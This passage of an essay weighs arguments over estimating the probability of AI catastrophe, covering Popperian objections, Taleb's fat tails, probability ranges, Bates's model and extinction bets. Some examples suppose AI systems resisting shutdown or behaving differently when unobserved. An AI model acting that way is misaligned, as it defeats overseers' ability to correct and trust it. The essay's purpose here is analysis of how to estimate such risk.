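Masrani's next argument is that science doesn't even try to find probable theories. He uses Popper's idea of content, meaning everything that follows logically from a statement. "It will rain on Monday and Tuesday" has more content than "It will rain on Monday", and it is less likely to be true. In general,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If rain on Monday has a 30% chance, and a wet Monday is followed by a wet Tuesday half the time, rain on both days has a 15% chance, half that of rain on Monday alone. The statement "It will rain on Monday or it won't" is certain but has no content. Masrani said that anyone who wanted only high probability could fill the textbooks with statements like that. Scientists want theories such as Einstein's, which rule out a great deal and so have a high risk of being wrong.

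This is good advice on which theories to test, but Bayesians want probabilities that fit the evidence, not necessarily high ones. A forecaster who has to say whether it will rain on Monday can't improve her score by answering an easier question. A government also has different aims from a physicist, because it wants to know how likely a disaster is, even if the word "disaster" has little content. The inequality is useful to a government mainly as a warning against vivid stories, since each added detail about how AI takes over makes the story less likely. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his six premises for the same reason.

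Masrani and Chugg give the example of satellite engineers, who rely on both general relativity and quantum mechanics although physicists know that the two theories conflict. If each theory is taken as a complete and exact account of the world, they can't both be true, so a Bayesian who becomes more confident in one has less probability left for the other. But new evidence for quantum mechanics gives nobody a reason to stop using relativity. Deutsch similarly argues that two theories that contradict each other have zero probability of both being true, yet we can learn a lot about the world from the two together.

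So a theory's probability of being exactly true is a poor measure of its value. Shapira answered that he doesn't need to settle which theory is true, only to be confident in the predictions that matter to the satellite, such as that it will stay in orbit. That seems right, and it limits how far the example counts against p(doom), because extinction is an event, like the satellite falling out of orbit, rather than a theory of physics.

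Popper and the philosopher David Miller published a more ambitious argument in *Nature* in 1983. They claimed to prove that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. Take the hypothesis H that advanced AI systems will resist being shut down both this year and next year, and let the evidence E be that they resist this year. Popper and Miller split H into two claims that together are equivalent to it:

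- "H or E", which follows from the evidence.
- "H or not E", which they regard as the part that goes beyond the evidence. Here it amounts to "if the systems resist this year, they will resist next year too".

Suppose someone starts with these probabilities:

| | Resist next year | Don't resist next year |
|---|---|---|
| Resist this year | 20% | 30% |
| Don't resist this year | 10% | 40% |

At first, H has a 20% chance. The if-then claim has a 70% chance, because it is false only in the top right-hand box. She then learns that the systems did resist this year, which leaves only the top row. H rises to 20/50, or 40%, but the if-then claim *falls* from 70% to 40%. The general formula for the change is

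P(H or not E | E) − P(H or not E) = −[1 − P(H | E)] × [1 − P(E)]

which can never be positive. Popper and Miller concluded that H became more probable only because it contains the evidence, and that the evidence counted against the rest.

The mathematics is correct, but critics such as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the claim that "H or not E" is the part of H that goes beyond the evidence. In the example, most people would say that this part is "the systems will resist next year". The evidence supported that claim by raising its probability from 30% (20% plus 10%) to 40%. The if-then claim became less probable because it was true by default in all the cases where the systems didn't resist this year, and the evidence ruled those cases out. Someone deciding what to do about next year's systems needs the probability that they will resist, not the probability of the if-then claim.

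### Prediction and prophecy

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which is a claim to know something that nobody can know yet. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse from what they know about the orbits of the earth and the moon. His main target is the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilization no better than a 50% chance of surviving the 21st century. Deutsch contrasts this with Russian roulette, where we know the odds because nothing the player thinks of will change them. He argues that the future of civilization depends on ideas people haven't had yet, so we don't know the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities.

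Deutsch adds that prophecy is biased towards pessimism, because people can see the problems ahead but not the solutions that nobody has found yet. Thomas Malthus predicted in 1798 that population would outrun the food supply, and he couldn't allow for later advances in farming. This is a fair warning to anyone estimating the risk from AI, but new knowledge also creates problems, and Malthus couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons either. The bias Deutsch describes might be small for a technology whose dangers are also undiscovered.

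Deutsch says a good explanation is "hard to vary", meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling it. In Masrani's example, someone who says the sun rises because a god is happy could as easily say that there are six gods, or that they are angry, but someone who says it rises because a round earth turns on its axis can't make the earth a cube without predicting the wrong sunrise. Masrani thinks stories about superintelligence are as easy to vary as the one about the god, because a sufficiently clever machine could do anything the storyteller needs.

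Shapira tested this idea with a thought experiment. A drunk friend flips an ordinary-looking coin ten times, gets an unremarkable mixture of heads and tails, and announces that the coin will *always* produce that exact sequence. His theory has far more content than the theory that the coin is fair, and is much harder to vary, yet nobody would believe it. Masrani wanted to flip the coin again. When Shapira ruled that out, his guests said they would bet against the friend, because they know how coins work and can't see how anyone could control one so precisely.

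A Bayesian would call that knowledge a prior. A fair coin produces any given sequence of ten flips once in 1,024 attempts, so the flips favour the friend's theory by 1,024 to 1. If his theory had a probability of one in a billion before the flips, its probability afterwards is still only about one in a million. Shapira put the chance that the coin was an ordinary fair one at about 97%. Chugg replied that he and Masrani were giving the same reasons as Shapira without attaching a number to them.

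Nobody can learn about extinction through repeated trials, as they can with a coin. Popper's answer was that we can let our theories die in our place. Researchers can criticize the claim that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe without waiting for one, because they can test some of its parts now, such as whether systems behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching. The comparison with the Rapture fails because such tests are possible. Some doom stories are as easy to vary as the story about the happy god, but experiments can count for or against Carlsmith's third premise, which is about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power.

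### Asking for the reasons

Chugg explained his objection to numbers using the example of two analysts who disagree about the risk of nuclear war over the next 50 years. One puts it at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 50. They will at once ask each other why, and start arguing about alliances, incentives and weapons. Chugg thinks this argument is all anyone needs, and that the new number they might agree on at the end adds nothing.

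Masrani had made a similar complaint about the philosopher Toby Ord in an earlier exchange of letters, *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. Ord starts from what he takes to be the experts' overall view, roughly a one in two chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too and puts the chance at 0.00001%. A third expert then shouts that the chance is a thousand times greater than one in two, which is impossible. Masrani argues that people can defend any number this way, and that nobody learns anything from the exchange.

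Masrani particularly dislikes comparisons between such numbers and real counts. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century at one in ten, in the same list as his figures for asteroids and for volcanoes, whose past eruptions geologists can count. Masrani thinks "probability" has a different meaning in the two cases, and that listing them together makes the AI guess look like a measurement. He doesn't object to people rating the strength of a belief from one to ten, as patients do on a doctor's questionnaire, provided they don't call the result a probability.

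It is reasonable to ask for reasons, but a forecaster can give them along with a number, as Carlsmith does in his table. Dropping the number would bring back the vague words that Alexander complained about. Ord's list may mislead readers, but labeling the figures that come from counts would solve that problem without removing the other figures.

The same exchange of letters discusses Tim Minto, one of Tetlock's best superforecasters, who knows Bayes' theorem but never used it while making and updating hundreds of forecasts. Masrani takes this as evidence that superforecasters succeed by criticizing their own ideas and correcting mistakes, as Popper recommended. He may well be right about how Minto thinks, but Minto still had to state probabilities, and Tetlock's team could tell that he was unusually good only by grading them.

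Chugg accepted that successful forecasting is the biggest challenge to his view. He said that a continued rise in superforecasters' accuracy, to 80% or 85%, would come close to refuting him. Their score on ForecastBench already corresponds to about 91% by the rough conversion given earlier. He could fairly answer that the questions may have been easy and that he asked for a rise over time. Either way, good scores on ordinary events would refute only the broad claim that numbers are useless without a data set.

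In a 2025 talk, Brett Hall, a podcaster who promotes Deutsch's ideas, complained that people on all sides of the AI debate, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom to those who want to speed AI up, assume that AI will create knowledge by some form of Bayesian reasoning. He traces this to a misunderstanding of how science produces new explanations. If he is right, some popular pictures of superintelligence are mistaken, but AI could still be dangerous, because a machine could also learn by conjecture and criticism, for instance by proposing proofs and having a program check them. Concluding that researchers won't find out how to build a creative machine also requires forecasting future knowledge, which Popper said was impossible.

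### Does a ranking already contain a probability?

Masrani won't give a probability for AI doom, but he will compare it with other things. A Bayesian can try to turn such comparisons into probabilities by using urns again. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is more likely than drawing the only white ball from an urn of 1,000 balls, but less likely than drawing it from an urn of 100, has a credence between 0.1% and 1%.

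The mathematician Bruno de Finetti and later Savage studied when a ranking of events determines a set of probabilities. The main conditions are these:

- She can compare any two events.
- If she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C.
- If neither A nor B can happen together with C, she ranks "A or C" above "B or C" exactly when she ranks A above B.
- The events include enough finely divided chances, such as draws from very large urns.

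If her ranking meets these conditions in their exact form, only one set of probabilities fits it. The last condition is essential. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg constructed a ranking with five basic outcomes that meets the other three conditions but fits no set of probabilities.

Masrani's ranking therefore doesn't commit him to a probability. He placed AI doom beside the Rapture, and neither has a known frequency. When Shapira asked whether extinction from any cause in the next century was more likely than one in a million, Masrani answered that numbers are meaningless. In effect he rejects the first condition by denying that he can compare every belief with a draw from an urn. His position is consistent, and the theorems don't refute it.

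Bayesians sometimes appeal instead to Cox's theorem, which starts from degrees of plausibility. *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* describes how the physicist E. T. Jaynes used the theorem to argue that probability theory is the only workable way to extend logic to uncertain claims. But the theorem assumes that a single number can represent how credible a claim is. The comment *probability theory does not extend logic* says this assumption undermines Jaynes's reading, since rival theories use a pair of numbers. Masrani calls the assumption the "credence assumption" and says people are free to reject it. His *re longtermism a response to the ea forum part 2* also disputes the use of Dutch books to show that the rules of probability are laws of rationality.

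Masrani is right that nobody has to accept these assumptions. But his comparison with the Rapture persuades listeners only because they already think the Rapture has practically no chance of happening. A legislator who heard it would conclude that she could ignore AI doom, just as if he had said "one in a billion", but she would have no figure to question.

### Deciding by criticism

If officials shouldn't use probabilities, they need another way to decide. Masrani proposes one in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*:

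1. Think of possible actions, and of arguments that each would have good results.
2. Criticize each action as hard as possible, and ask other people to do the same.
3. Repeat the first two steps, for longer if the decision is important, and keep looking for new options.
4. Choose the action that best survives the criticism. If more than one survives, keep going.

Scott Alexander imagined a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. The president has no statistical model of alien visits, but he would alert the military and not the banana plantations. Alexander thinks this implies that the president judges the aliens more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani replies that the president merely thinks of both actions, sees that alerting the plantations would achieve nothing, and asks his advisers to criticize the idea of alerting the military.

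Masrani also argues that decisions can't begin with expected value. Before calculating it, a person has to choose which options, outcomes and probabilities to include, and if she made those choices by expected value too, she would never start. He admits that criticism has the same problem, because every criticism can itself be criticized. He still accepts expected value as one kind of criticism, suited to cases such as Go, where the goal is clear and a computer can play as many games as needed.

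The method's main strength is that it helps people find new options. When a friend asked Masrani whether to quit his job, they discussed going part-time, taking leave and changing the parts of the job he disliked. A legislature could treat the licence law for large AI models in the same way, and find changes that arguing over whether p(doom) is 2% or 10% would not produce. If critics say small companies couldn't afford a licence, the drafters could exempt them, and if critics say the government has too few inspectors, it could begin with compulsory reports of serious accidents.

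The method has more trouble with the objection that the danger is too remote to justify the cost. Suppose the law would cost the industry $10 billion a year. Its opponents call extinction far-fetched, and its supporters call it a serious possibility. Both sides could give reasons, but someone would eventually have to decide how far-fetched the danger must be before the law is not worth its cost. Masrani's conditions for using expected value exclude this case, and he offers no other way to weigh the objection. His instruction to keep going until one option survives also assumes that there is time, while companies continue to build more powerful systems.

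Masrani's own view of AI risk has changed. In the 2020 exchange of letters, he wrote that he cared about the risks of unaligned AI and thought "we need to act". He said he had first decided to do nothing, but Yudkowsky, Alexander and others had successfully criticized that decision, and devoting time and money to the problem was now the most defensible choice. By 2024 he was comparing AI doom to the Rapture, although he told Shapira that he hadn't read all of Yudkowsky's work and was open to changing his mind. People should change their minds when they hear better arguments, but a government that had followed his 2020 advice couldn't tell from either statement how close the decision had been, or how much of its spending to cut when he changed his mind.

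## The objection that one probability says too little about the risk

Masrani refuses to put a number on AI doom. Other critics use probabilities themselves but think a single figure, such as Hubinger's 10%, leaves out too much. The best known is Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events. In a statement on the Covid-19 pandemic, Taleb (2020) dismissed research on superforecasters as a "masquerade" because it covers whether something will happen but not how bad it will be.

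Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, explains the difference with a story about a trader who tells his manager that the market will probably go up but has bet on it going down. The manager is furious, but the trader's forecast and bet are consistent. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, a bet on the fall earns 2.3% on average.

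### Two risks with the same probability

Forecasters are usually asked whether a loss will exceed some threshold K. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of exceeding a given size roughly follows a power law:

P(loss > x) = (L/x)^α

L sets the scale, and the exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. When α is small, the distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that enormous losses are unlikely but not negligible. If α is more than 1, the average size of the losses that exceed K is

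K × α/(α − 1)

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of two risks a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. If the first risk has a tail exponent of 1.5, its disasters that pass a million deaths kill 3 million people on average. If the second has a tail exponent of 1.1, the average is 11 million. With the 1% chance included, the expected deaths from these disasters are 30,000 for the first risk and 110,000 for the second. No scoring rule applied to the question "Will more than a million people die?" could reveal this difference.

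Human height has a thin tail. Most men over 2.1 metres are only slightly over, so if you know that a man is above that threshold, you know almost exactly how tall he is. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) adds that a fatter tail can make a loss *less* likely to pass a threshold while raising the expected loss. A forecaster could therefore be right to lower her probability even though the risk had become worse.

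### Tetlock's reply and the rejoinder

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the superforecasting research was never meant to measure extreme losses. IARPA wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and it chose events its question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and his coauthors compared Taleb to someone who dismisses a 30% improvement in human eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away.

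They also argue that forecasting and precaution are separate jobs. Forecasters try to tell real threats from harmless ones, and officials decide how many false alarms to accept. By their rough figures, an official who wants to catch 84% of real threats will also raise the alarm in 50% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 67% with ordinary forecasters. The advantage shrinks for very cautious officials. Catching 99% of real threats means false alarms in 90% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 96% with ordinary ones, so someone as cautious as Taleb would gain little from better forecasts.

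Tetlock and colleagues mainly argue that precaution depends on probabilities too. Taleb says that uncertainty makes decisions about precaution easy, and gives the example of a passenger who gets off a plane because they doubt the pilot's skill. When the survival of a whole system is at stake, he wants "evidence of no harm" before anyone takes the risk. Tetlock and colleagues answer that this rule would let anyone with a frightening enough story block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and his co-authors had accepted that some claims of risk are frivolous, but nobody can identify those without judging how likely the claims are to be true.

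This seems right, and the plane example makes precaution look easier than it is, because the passenger can take another flight. Slowing down AI could cause deaths, for instance by delaying a treatment for the next pandemic. However, Tetlock and colleagues also concede that their methods probably improve estimates less as events become rarer, which makes superforecasters' success a weaker argument for trusting p(doom).

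Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split the expected loss from disasters above the threshold into two terms:

K × P(loss > K) + ∫ P(loss > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

A forecasting tournament scores only the probability in the first term. In the example with an exponent of 1.1, the first term is 10,000 deaths and the integral is 100,000.

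Taleb and colleagues also show that a modest error about probability can become a much larger error about size. Under a power law with minimum loss L and tail exponent α, the loss exceeded with probability p is L × p^(−1/α). If α is 0.5, an error in the probability by a factor of 10 becomes an error in the size by a factor of 100. They put α below 1 for pandemics and wars, which makes the average loss infinite.

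They doubt that better probabilities help anyone in practice, and ask what an official would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea were 17% instead of 15%. The official would probably do nothing differently. But Tetlock and colleagues had asked what a US president would have done in late 2019 if his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. A change that large could well have altered his decisions.

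### How far this applies to extinction

Taleb treats the number of victims as unlimited because the actual limit, the whole population, is usually so far above the tolls in question. But the forecasting studies set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at 10% of humanity, or about 800 million deaths, so the toll can be at most ten times the threshold. If we count any result from the formula above 8 billion deaths as 8 billion, the average toll above the threshold is 1.9 billion for an exponent of 1.5 and 2.4 billion for 1.1. With this limit, the fatter tail of the 1.1 exponent makes the average about 30% higher, whereas without a limit it made the average almost four times as high.

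For extinction, the threshold is also the largest possible death toll, so multiplying the probability by 8 billion gives the expected number of deaths. Someone who also cares about the generations that would never be born has to decide how many there would have been and how much they count, because neither can be worked out from the death toll.

Taleb's criticism applies much better to p(doom) as people use it in conversation. He compares a forecast of "collapse" or "disaster" to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to everyone who is "very ill". A p(doom) that covers both extinction and a loss of control that everyone survives has the same defect. The forecasting studies partly avoid this defect because their participants estimate the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction separately.

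Nassim Taleb's own method is of little use for AI. He and Pasquale Cirillo estimated the tail exponent for pandemics from records of past ones, but there are no records of AI disasters to estimate one from.

### Giving a range

Some philosophers would replace the single figure with an imprecise credence, a range such as 0.1% to 10%. They often describe it as a committee whose members each have a precise credence within the range. Every member updates by Bayes' theorem, so evidence that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not moves the range to about 0.3% to 25%.

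Someone whose range is 0.1% to 10% thinks catastrophe is less likely than drawing the only white ball from an urn of five balls, because her whole range is below 20%. She has no view on whether it is more likely than drawing the only white ball from an urn of 100, because that chance, 1%, falls inside her range. Her position is between Masrani's, which rejects such comparisons, and the standard Bayesian's, which always allows them.

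Deciding what to do is harder with a range. Suppose a law would cost $100 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage. Its expected benefit is $10 billion if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and $1 trillion if the chance is 10%. Several rules are available:

- A cautious rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on a formal footing in 1989, compares the worst expected result of each option. With the law, the country loses $100 billion. Without it, the expected loss could be as high as $1 trillion, so the legislature should pass the law.
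- A permissive rule, associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Passing the law is best at 10% and rejecting it is best at 0.1%, so the legislature may do either.
- A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected results. The legislature should pass the law if it gives the worst one a weight of more than about 9%.

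All of these rules still require judgement. For this law, the cautious rule gives the same answer as believing the 10% figure, and the permissive rule gives no answer. The Hurwicz rule requires a weight that can't be determined from evidence.

The philosopher James Joyce defends ranges by arguing that a precise credence often goes beyond the evidence. If you know nothing about a coin and treat every possible bias as equally likely, you must think that getting fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses (a chance of 17/101) is very slightly more likely than rolling a one with a fair die (1/6). Joyce doubts that anyone's evidence could support such an exact comparison. Similarly, someone who gives extinction a probability of exactly 5% must think it more likely than drawing a white ball from an urn with 49 white balls in 1,000, and less likely than drawing one from an urn with 51 in 1,000.

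Adam Elga, another philosopher, argued in 2010 that rational people must have precise credences because ranges lead to bad choices. His argument can be adapted to the range of 0.1% to 10%. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if an AI-assisted attack shuts down a national power grid this year, an event to which someone gives that range. She receives two offers, one straight after the other, and knows about both in advance:

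1. She can buy the ticket for $4. By her range, this is worth between −$3.90 and +$6.
2. She can sell an identical ticket for $5. This is worth between −$5 and +$4.90.

If she accepts both, she makes $1 whatever happens. Yet under the cautious rule she must reject each of them, since each might have a negative expected value, and under the permissive rule she may do so. Anyone with a precise credence would accept at least one, because buying is worthwhile at any credence above 4% and selling at any credence below 5%.

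Defenders of ranges reply that she should plan for both offers together. But if she turns down the first anyway, she still has to decide whether to accept the second. Elga argues that her earlier refusal shouldn't affect her answer, because it doesn't change what the second offer would pay.

His argument matters for governments, which make many related decisions. One department could reject a safety measure because the risk might be only 0.1%, while another rejects a useful AI system because the risk might be 10%, and the country could end up worse off than if both had used 3%. This is a reason to adopt a single working figure, but it doesn't show that the evidence supports that figure over nearby ones, so officials can act on 3% and still publish the range. Anyone who can't justify 3% will also struggle to justify 0.1% and 10%, because the ends of the range are guesses too.

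### Bates's model

A range doesn't show which of its values are more likely. Alex Bates, a health economist, tried to add that information in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 contest in which the Future Fund offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. He argues that the spread of possible risks matters at least as much as the central estimate.

A small model shows how his argument works. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong. For each of them we think the probability is either 10% or 90%, with equal chances, and the six are independent. That makes 64 equally likely combinations:

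| Factors at 90% | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 6 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.008% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.0009% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |

The mean risk is 0.5 to the sixth power, or about 1.6%. The median is only 0.07%, and 57 of the 64 combinations have a risk below the mean. One low factor is enough to make the product small, and high factors can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. The combination in which all six factors are high contributes more than half of the mean.

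Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's six premises but assuming that human-level AI gets built. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. He then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe. For each step he picked one respondent's answer at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6% as his headline figure. That figure matches the mean of the small model only by coincidence, because he averaged in a different way.

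His method assumes that the six answers are unrelated, and he admits that it is "incredibly brittle" if they aren't. In the small model, if all six factors were always high or low together, the mean would be about 27%. In the survey, the ordinary mean was just under 10% when he mixed different respondents' answers, but about 17% when he kept each respondent's answers together. Some of that difference may come from respondents' general optimism or pessimism, but some may come from real connections between the steps. For instance, if AI is much more capable than people expect, companies will be keener to use it and it will be harder to stop.

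### Which figure should a decision-maker use?

Bates jokes that a clothes shop shouldn't stock trousers with 1.97 legs just because its customers have 1.97 legs on average. But the shop's supplier could use that average to decide how much cloth to order. A government deciding how much to spend on protecting against a catastrophe is more like the supplier.

Decisions based on expected value depend on the mean risk, because if the loss is the same in every possible world, the expected loss is the mean risk times that loss. If there were 6,400 planets, 100 for each combination in the table, about 100 would suffer a catastrophe, as the mean implies, but someone who relied on the median would expect five. For the $100 billion law, the expected benefit is $156 billion using the mean and $7 billion using the median, so a legislature that used the median would reject a law well worth its cost.

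The median also depends on how we divide up the possible worlds. Suppose we described each world completely, including everything developers will discover and do. A catastrophe would either happen in a given world or not, so each world's risk would be 100% or 0%. The mean would still be 1.6%, but the median would be zero, as it would be for any mean below 50%.

The method of Sandberg and his colleagues suits the question about aliens because the average number of civilizations differs from the chance that there are none. If a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. With AI, the mean of the possible risks is itself the probability of catastrophe, so there is no similar puzzle to dissolve.

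### Averaging odds

Bates's 1.6% comes from the geometric mean of the odds. If three experts put the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, their ordinary average is 3.7%. The geometric mean of their odds is the cube root of 1/999 × 1/99 × 1/9, or about 1/96, which is a probability of 1.0%.

Supporters of this method point out that an ordinary average hardly changes if the expert with the lowest estimate says 0.001% instead of 0.1%, although she then thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller. The method also fits with Bayes' theorem. If new evidence triples every expert's odds, the pooled odds triple too, which isn't generally true of an ordinary average.

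Critics reply that the method gives extreme answers too much influence, since a single 0% makes the pooled figure zero. Bates had to change 0% answers to 1% and 100% answers to 99%. Removing outlying answers, including the lowest tenth, raised his headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

Averaging the odds can be a sensible way to combine opinions from people who each have part of the evidence, but it is the wrong way to handle uncertainty about which world we live in. Suppose a coin has either a 1% or a 49% chance of landing heads, with equal probability, and you can win $80 on heads or lose $20 on tails. Averaging the odds gives heads about 9%, so you would turn down the bet. But the chance of heads is 25%, so a thousand such bets on different coins would earn about $5,000 on average. Bates describes his 5,000 results as worlds we might live in, so the figure for expected losses is their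 ordinary mean, just under 10%.

### What the spread is useful for

The spread does matter if research can narrow it before the government has to act. In the small model, suppose scientists could find out whether one of the six factors is 10% or 90%. If it is 90%, the risk of catastrophe rises to 2.8% and the $100 billion law has a net benefit of $181 billion. If it is 10%, the risk falls to 0.3% and the legislature can drop the law. On average, the country gains about $91 billion, compared with $56 billion if the legislature passes the law without the research. The research is therefore worth up to about $34 billion if the answer arrives in time. It would be worth nothing if the risk were 1.6% and no finding could change that estimate.

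This puts a value on how much further study would change an estimate, which is the question Friedman and Zeckhauser raise. It also supports Bates's most useful recommendation, to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. He suggests starting with whether people could stop an AI system that was trying to take control. Respondents who called themselves experts gave such a system a 76% chance of succeeding, compared with 57% for the whole sample. The two groups differed far less on most of the other steps.

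The spread also affects which policies are worth adopting. In the small model, seven of the 64 combinations account for about 89% of the expected loss. A policy that works only when at least three of the factors are low would succeed in 42 of the 64 combinations, but those 42 account for less than 2% of the expected loss, so it would prevent little harm.

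## Whether a market can price an AI catastrophe

A government can use a market price to estimate the probability of an election result. Estimating the mean risk of an AI catastrophe this way is a problem when the catastrophe is extinction because, as Liron Shapira pointed out, nobody could collect the winnings. This problem also affects people who bet on survival.

### A contract that cannot pay its winners

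Suppose an exchange offers a contract that pays $1 if AI has killed everyone within nine years. A trader would normally pay up to 10 cents for a $1 contract on an event she thinks is 10% likely, but this one is worth nothing to her, whether she thinks extinction is 10% or 90% likely. If she buys it for 5 cents and humanity survives, she loses 5 cents. If humanity dies out, there is nobody to pay her and nothing to spend the dollar on.

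Selling "yes" contracts, on the other hand, looks like a sure profit, because someone who sells one for 20 cents keeps the money in every future she survives. If selling had no other cost, worried and unworried traders would all sell, and the price would fall towards zero whatever they believed about the risk.

The other cost is waiting. Exchanges make traders put up their stakes in advance, so when "yes" trades at 20 cents, a bet on survival means paying 80 cents for a "no" contract and waiting nine years for a dollar. In government bonds at 4%, 80 cents would grow to $1.14 over the same period. Both investments are worthless after extinction, so the trader's view of the risk doesn't affect the comparison. If the exchange pays no interest on stakes, "no" beats the bond only when it costs less than

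$1 / 1.04⁹ ≈ 70 cents

At that price, "yes" costs about 30 cents. If enthusiasts push "yes" up to 25 cents, nobody who cares only about money has a reason to push it back down, and a price of 3 cents would be just as stable. This 30-cent threshold also drops as the deadline approaches, to 11 cents with three years left and 4 cents with one. An observer could easily mistake the resulting fall in price for a sign that traders are less afraid.

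Long contracts on ordinary events have a milder form of this problem. Over the same nine years and with the same 4% bonds, two traders would both prefer a bet to a bond only if their probabilities differed by at least 42 percentage points. An exchange could solve this by paying interest on stakes. But for an extinction contract, interest would only remove the cost of selling, and the price would fall towards zero.

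A trader might still buy "yes" in the hope of selling it for more after a frightening headline. She and the other traders would then be forecasting one another's mood, which doesn't require an opinion about AI.

Contracts like this exist on Manifold, where people trade with play money. In September 2024, a Manifold page headed *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* listed "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2030?" at 7%. It also listed a version at 12% that resolves as "N/A" in 2027, which means that the site cancels the question and returns the stakes. Cancelling the question removes the reward for every bet, including a bet on survival, so the 12% is close to an opinion poll. Both versions concern practically the same event, so the gap between them can't come from a difference in the risk. With real money and 4% bonds, nobody would have had a reason to correct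 either price, since both were below the threshold for that period, which was about 19 cents.

A contract could pay survivors $1 if an AI catastrophe killed more than 10% of humanity. Its price would then depend on what traders expected to happen to the exchange. Someone who gives such a catastrophe a 5% chance, and thinks she would have a 45% chance of surviving it and getting paid, would value the contract at 2.25 cents. If she also expects to need money twice as badly afterwards, she would value it at 4.5 cents. An official who saw only the price couldn't separate her estimate of the risk from her guesses about getting paid and needing the money.

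### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can get around the payout problem if the optimist pays at the start. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes the best-known bet of this kind. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. The world doesn't count as ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky gets some benefit even if he is right, because he can spend the $100 while he is alive.

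Readers can infer almost nothing from the terms about how likely Caplan thinks extinction is. Doubling his money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and he describes the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that. He would have accepted the same terms for the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect afterward anyway.

Yudkowsky's side of the bet seems more informative, but it puts a lower limit on a person's credence in extinction only if he has no savings and no cheaper credit, and cares only about the money. If Yudkowsky values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, adjusted for inflation, he breaks even at a 50% chance of extinction. If he discounts future money by 2% a year, the figure is about 35%. But a bank can't collect on a loan after extinction either, and someone who can borrow $100 at 3% above inflation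 would owe $147 in 2030 instead of the bet's $200. The loan is therefore the better deal at any probability of extinction, and spending savings would be cheaper still. Yudkowsky also had a motive besides the money, since he asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to use Caplan's perfect record in public bets to save the world.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) describes Caplan's second bet, made that year with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will repay $500 plus inflation if the world is still here on January 1, 2030, a return of at least 19% a year. Caplan adds that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, though he says people who took their own pessimism seriously obviously would.

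The taunt that people who fear AI extinction should be borrowing heavily is fair against someone who gives extinction a 50% chance within four years, because that person should be willing to borrow at up to 19% a year. It doesn't work against most people who worry about AI. Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade comes to about 1% a year, which would justify paying roughly one extra percentage point of interest. Few people would change their mortgage for that, and someone who hopes to prevent the disaster would still have to repay the debt if she succeeded.

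Trust is a problem for larger bets, because a pessimist who expects to be dead by 2030 has little reason to keep $500 ready to repay the optimist. If the optimist asks him to put the $500 in a locked account, he has $250 less to spend before 2030 than without the bet. According to Caplan, nobody took up his offer in the nine years between his bets with Yudkowsky and Colbourn.

### Contracts on earlier events

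Traders can also bet on something that would happen before a catastrophe, while an exchange could still pay. In August 2026 a group including the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll made such a bet, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and wins if US output per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll's side staked $240,000 that it won't.

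At odds of 4 to 1, MacAskill's side breaks even at a probability of 20%. But a country with 15% growth would be much richer, so an extra dollar might matter less to its people. If it mattered half as much, the break-even probability would be 33%.

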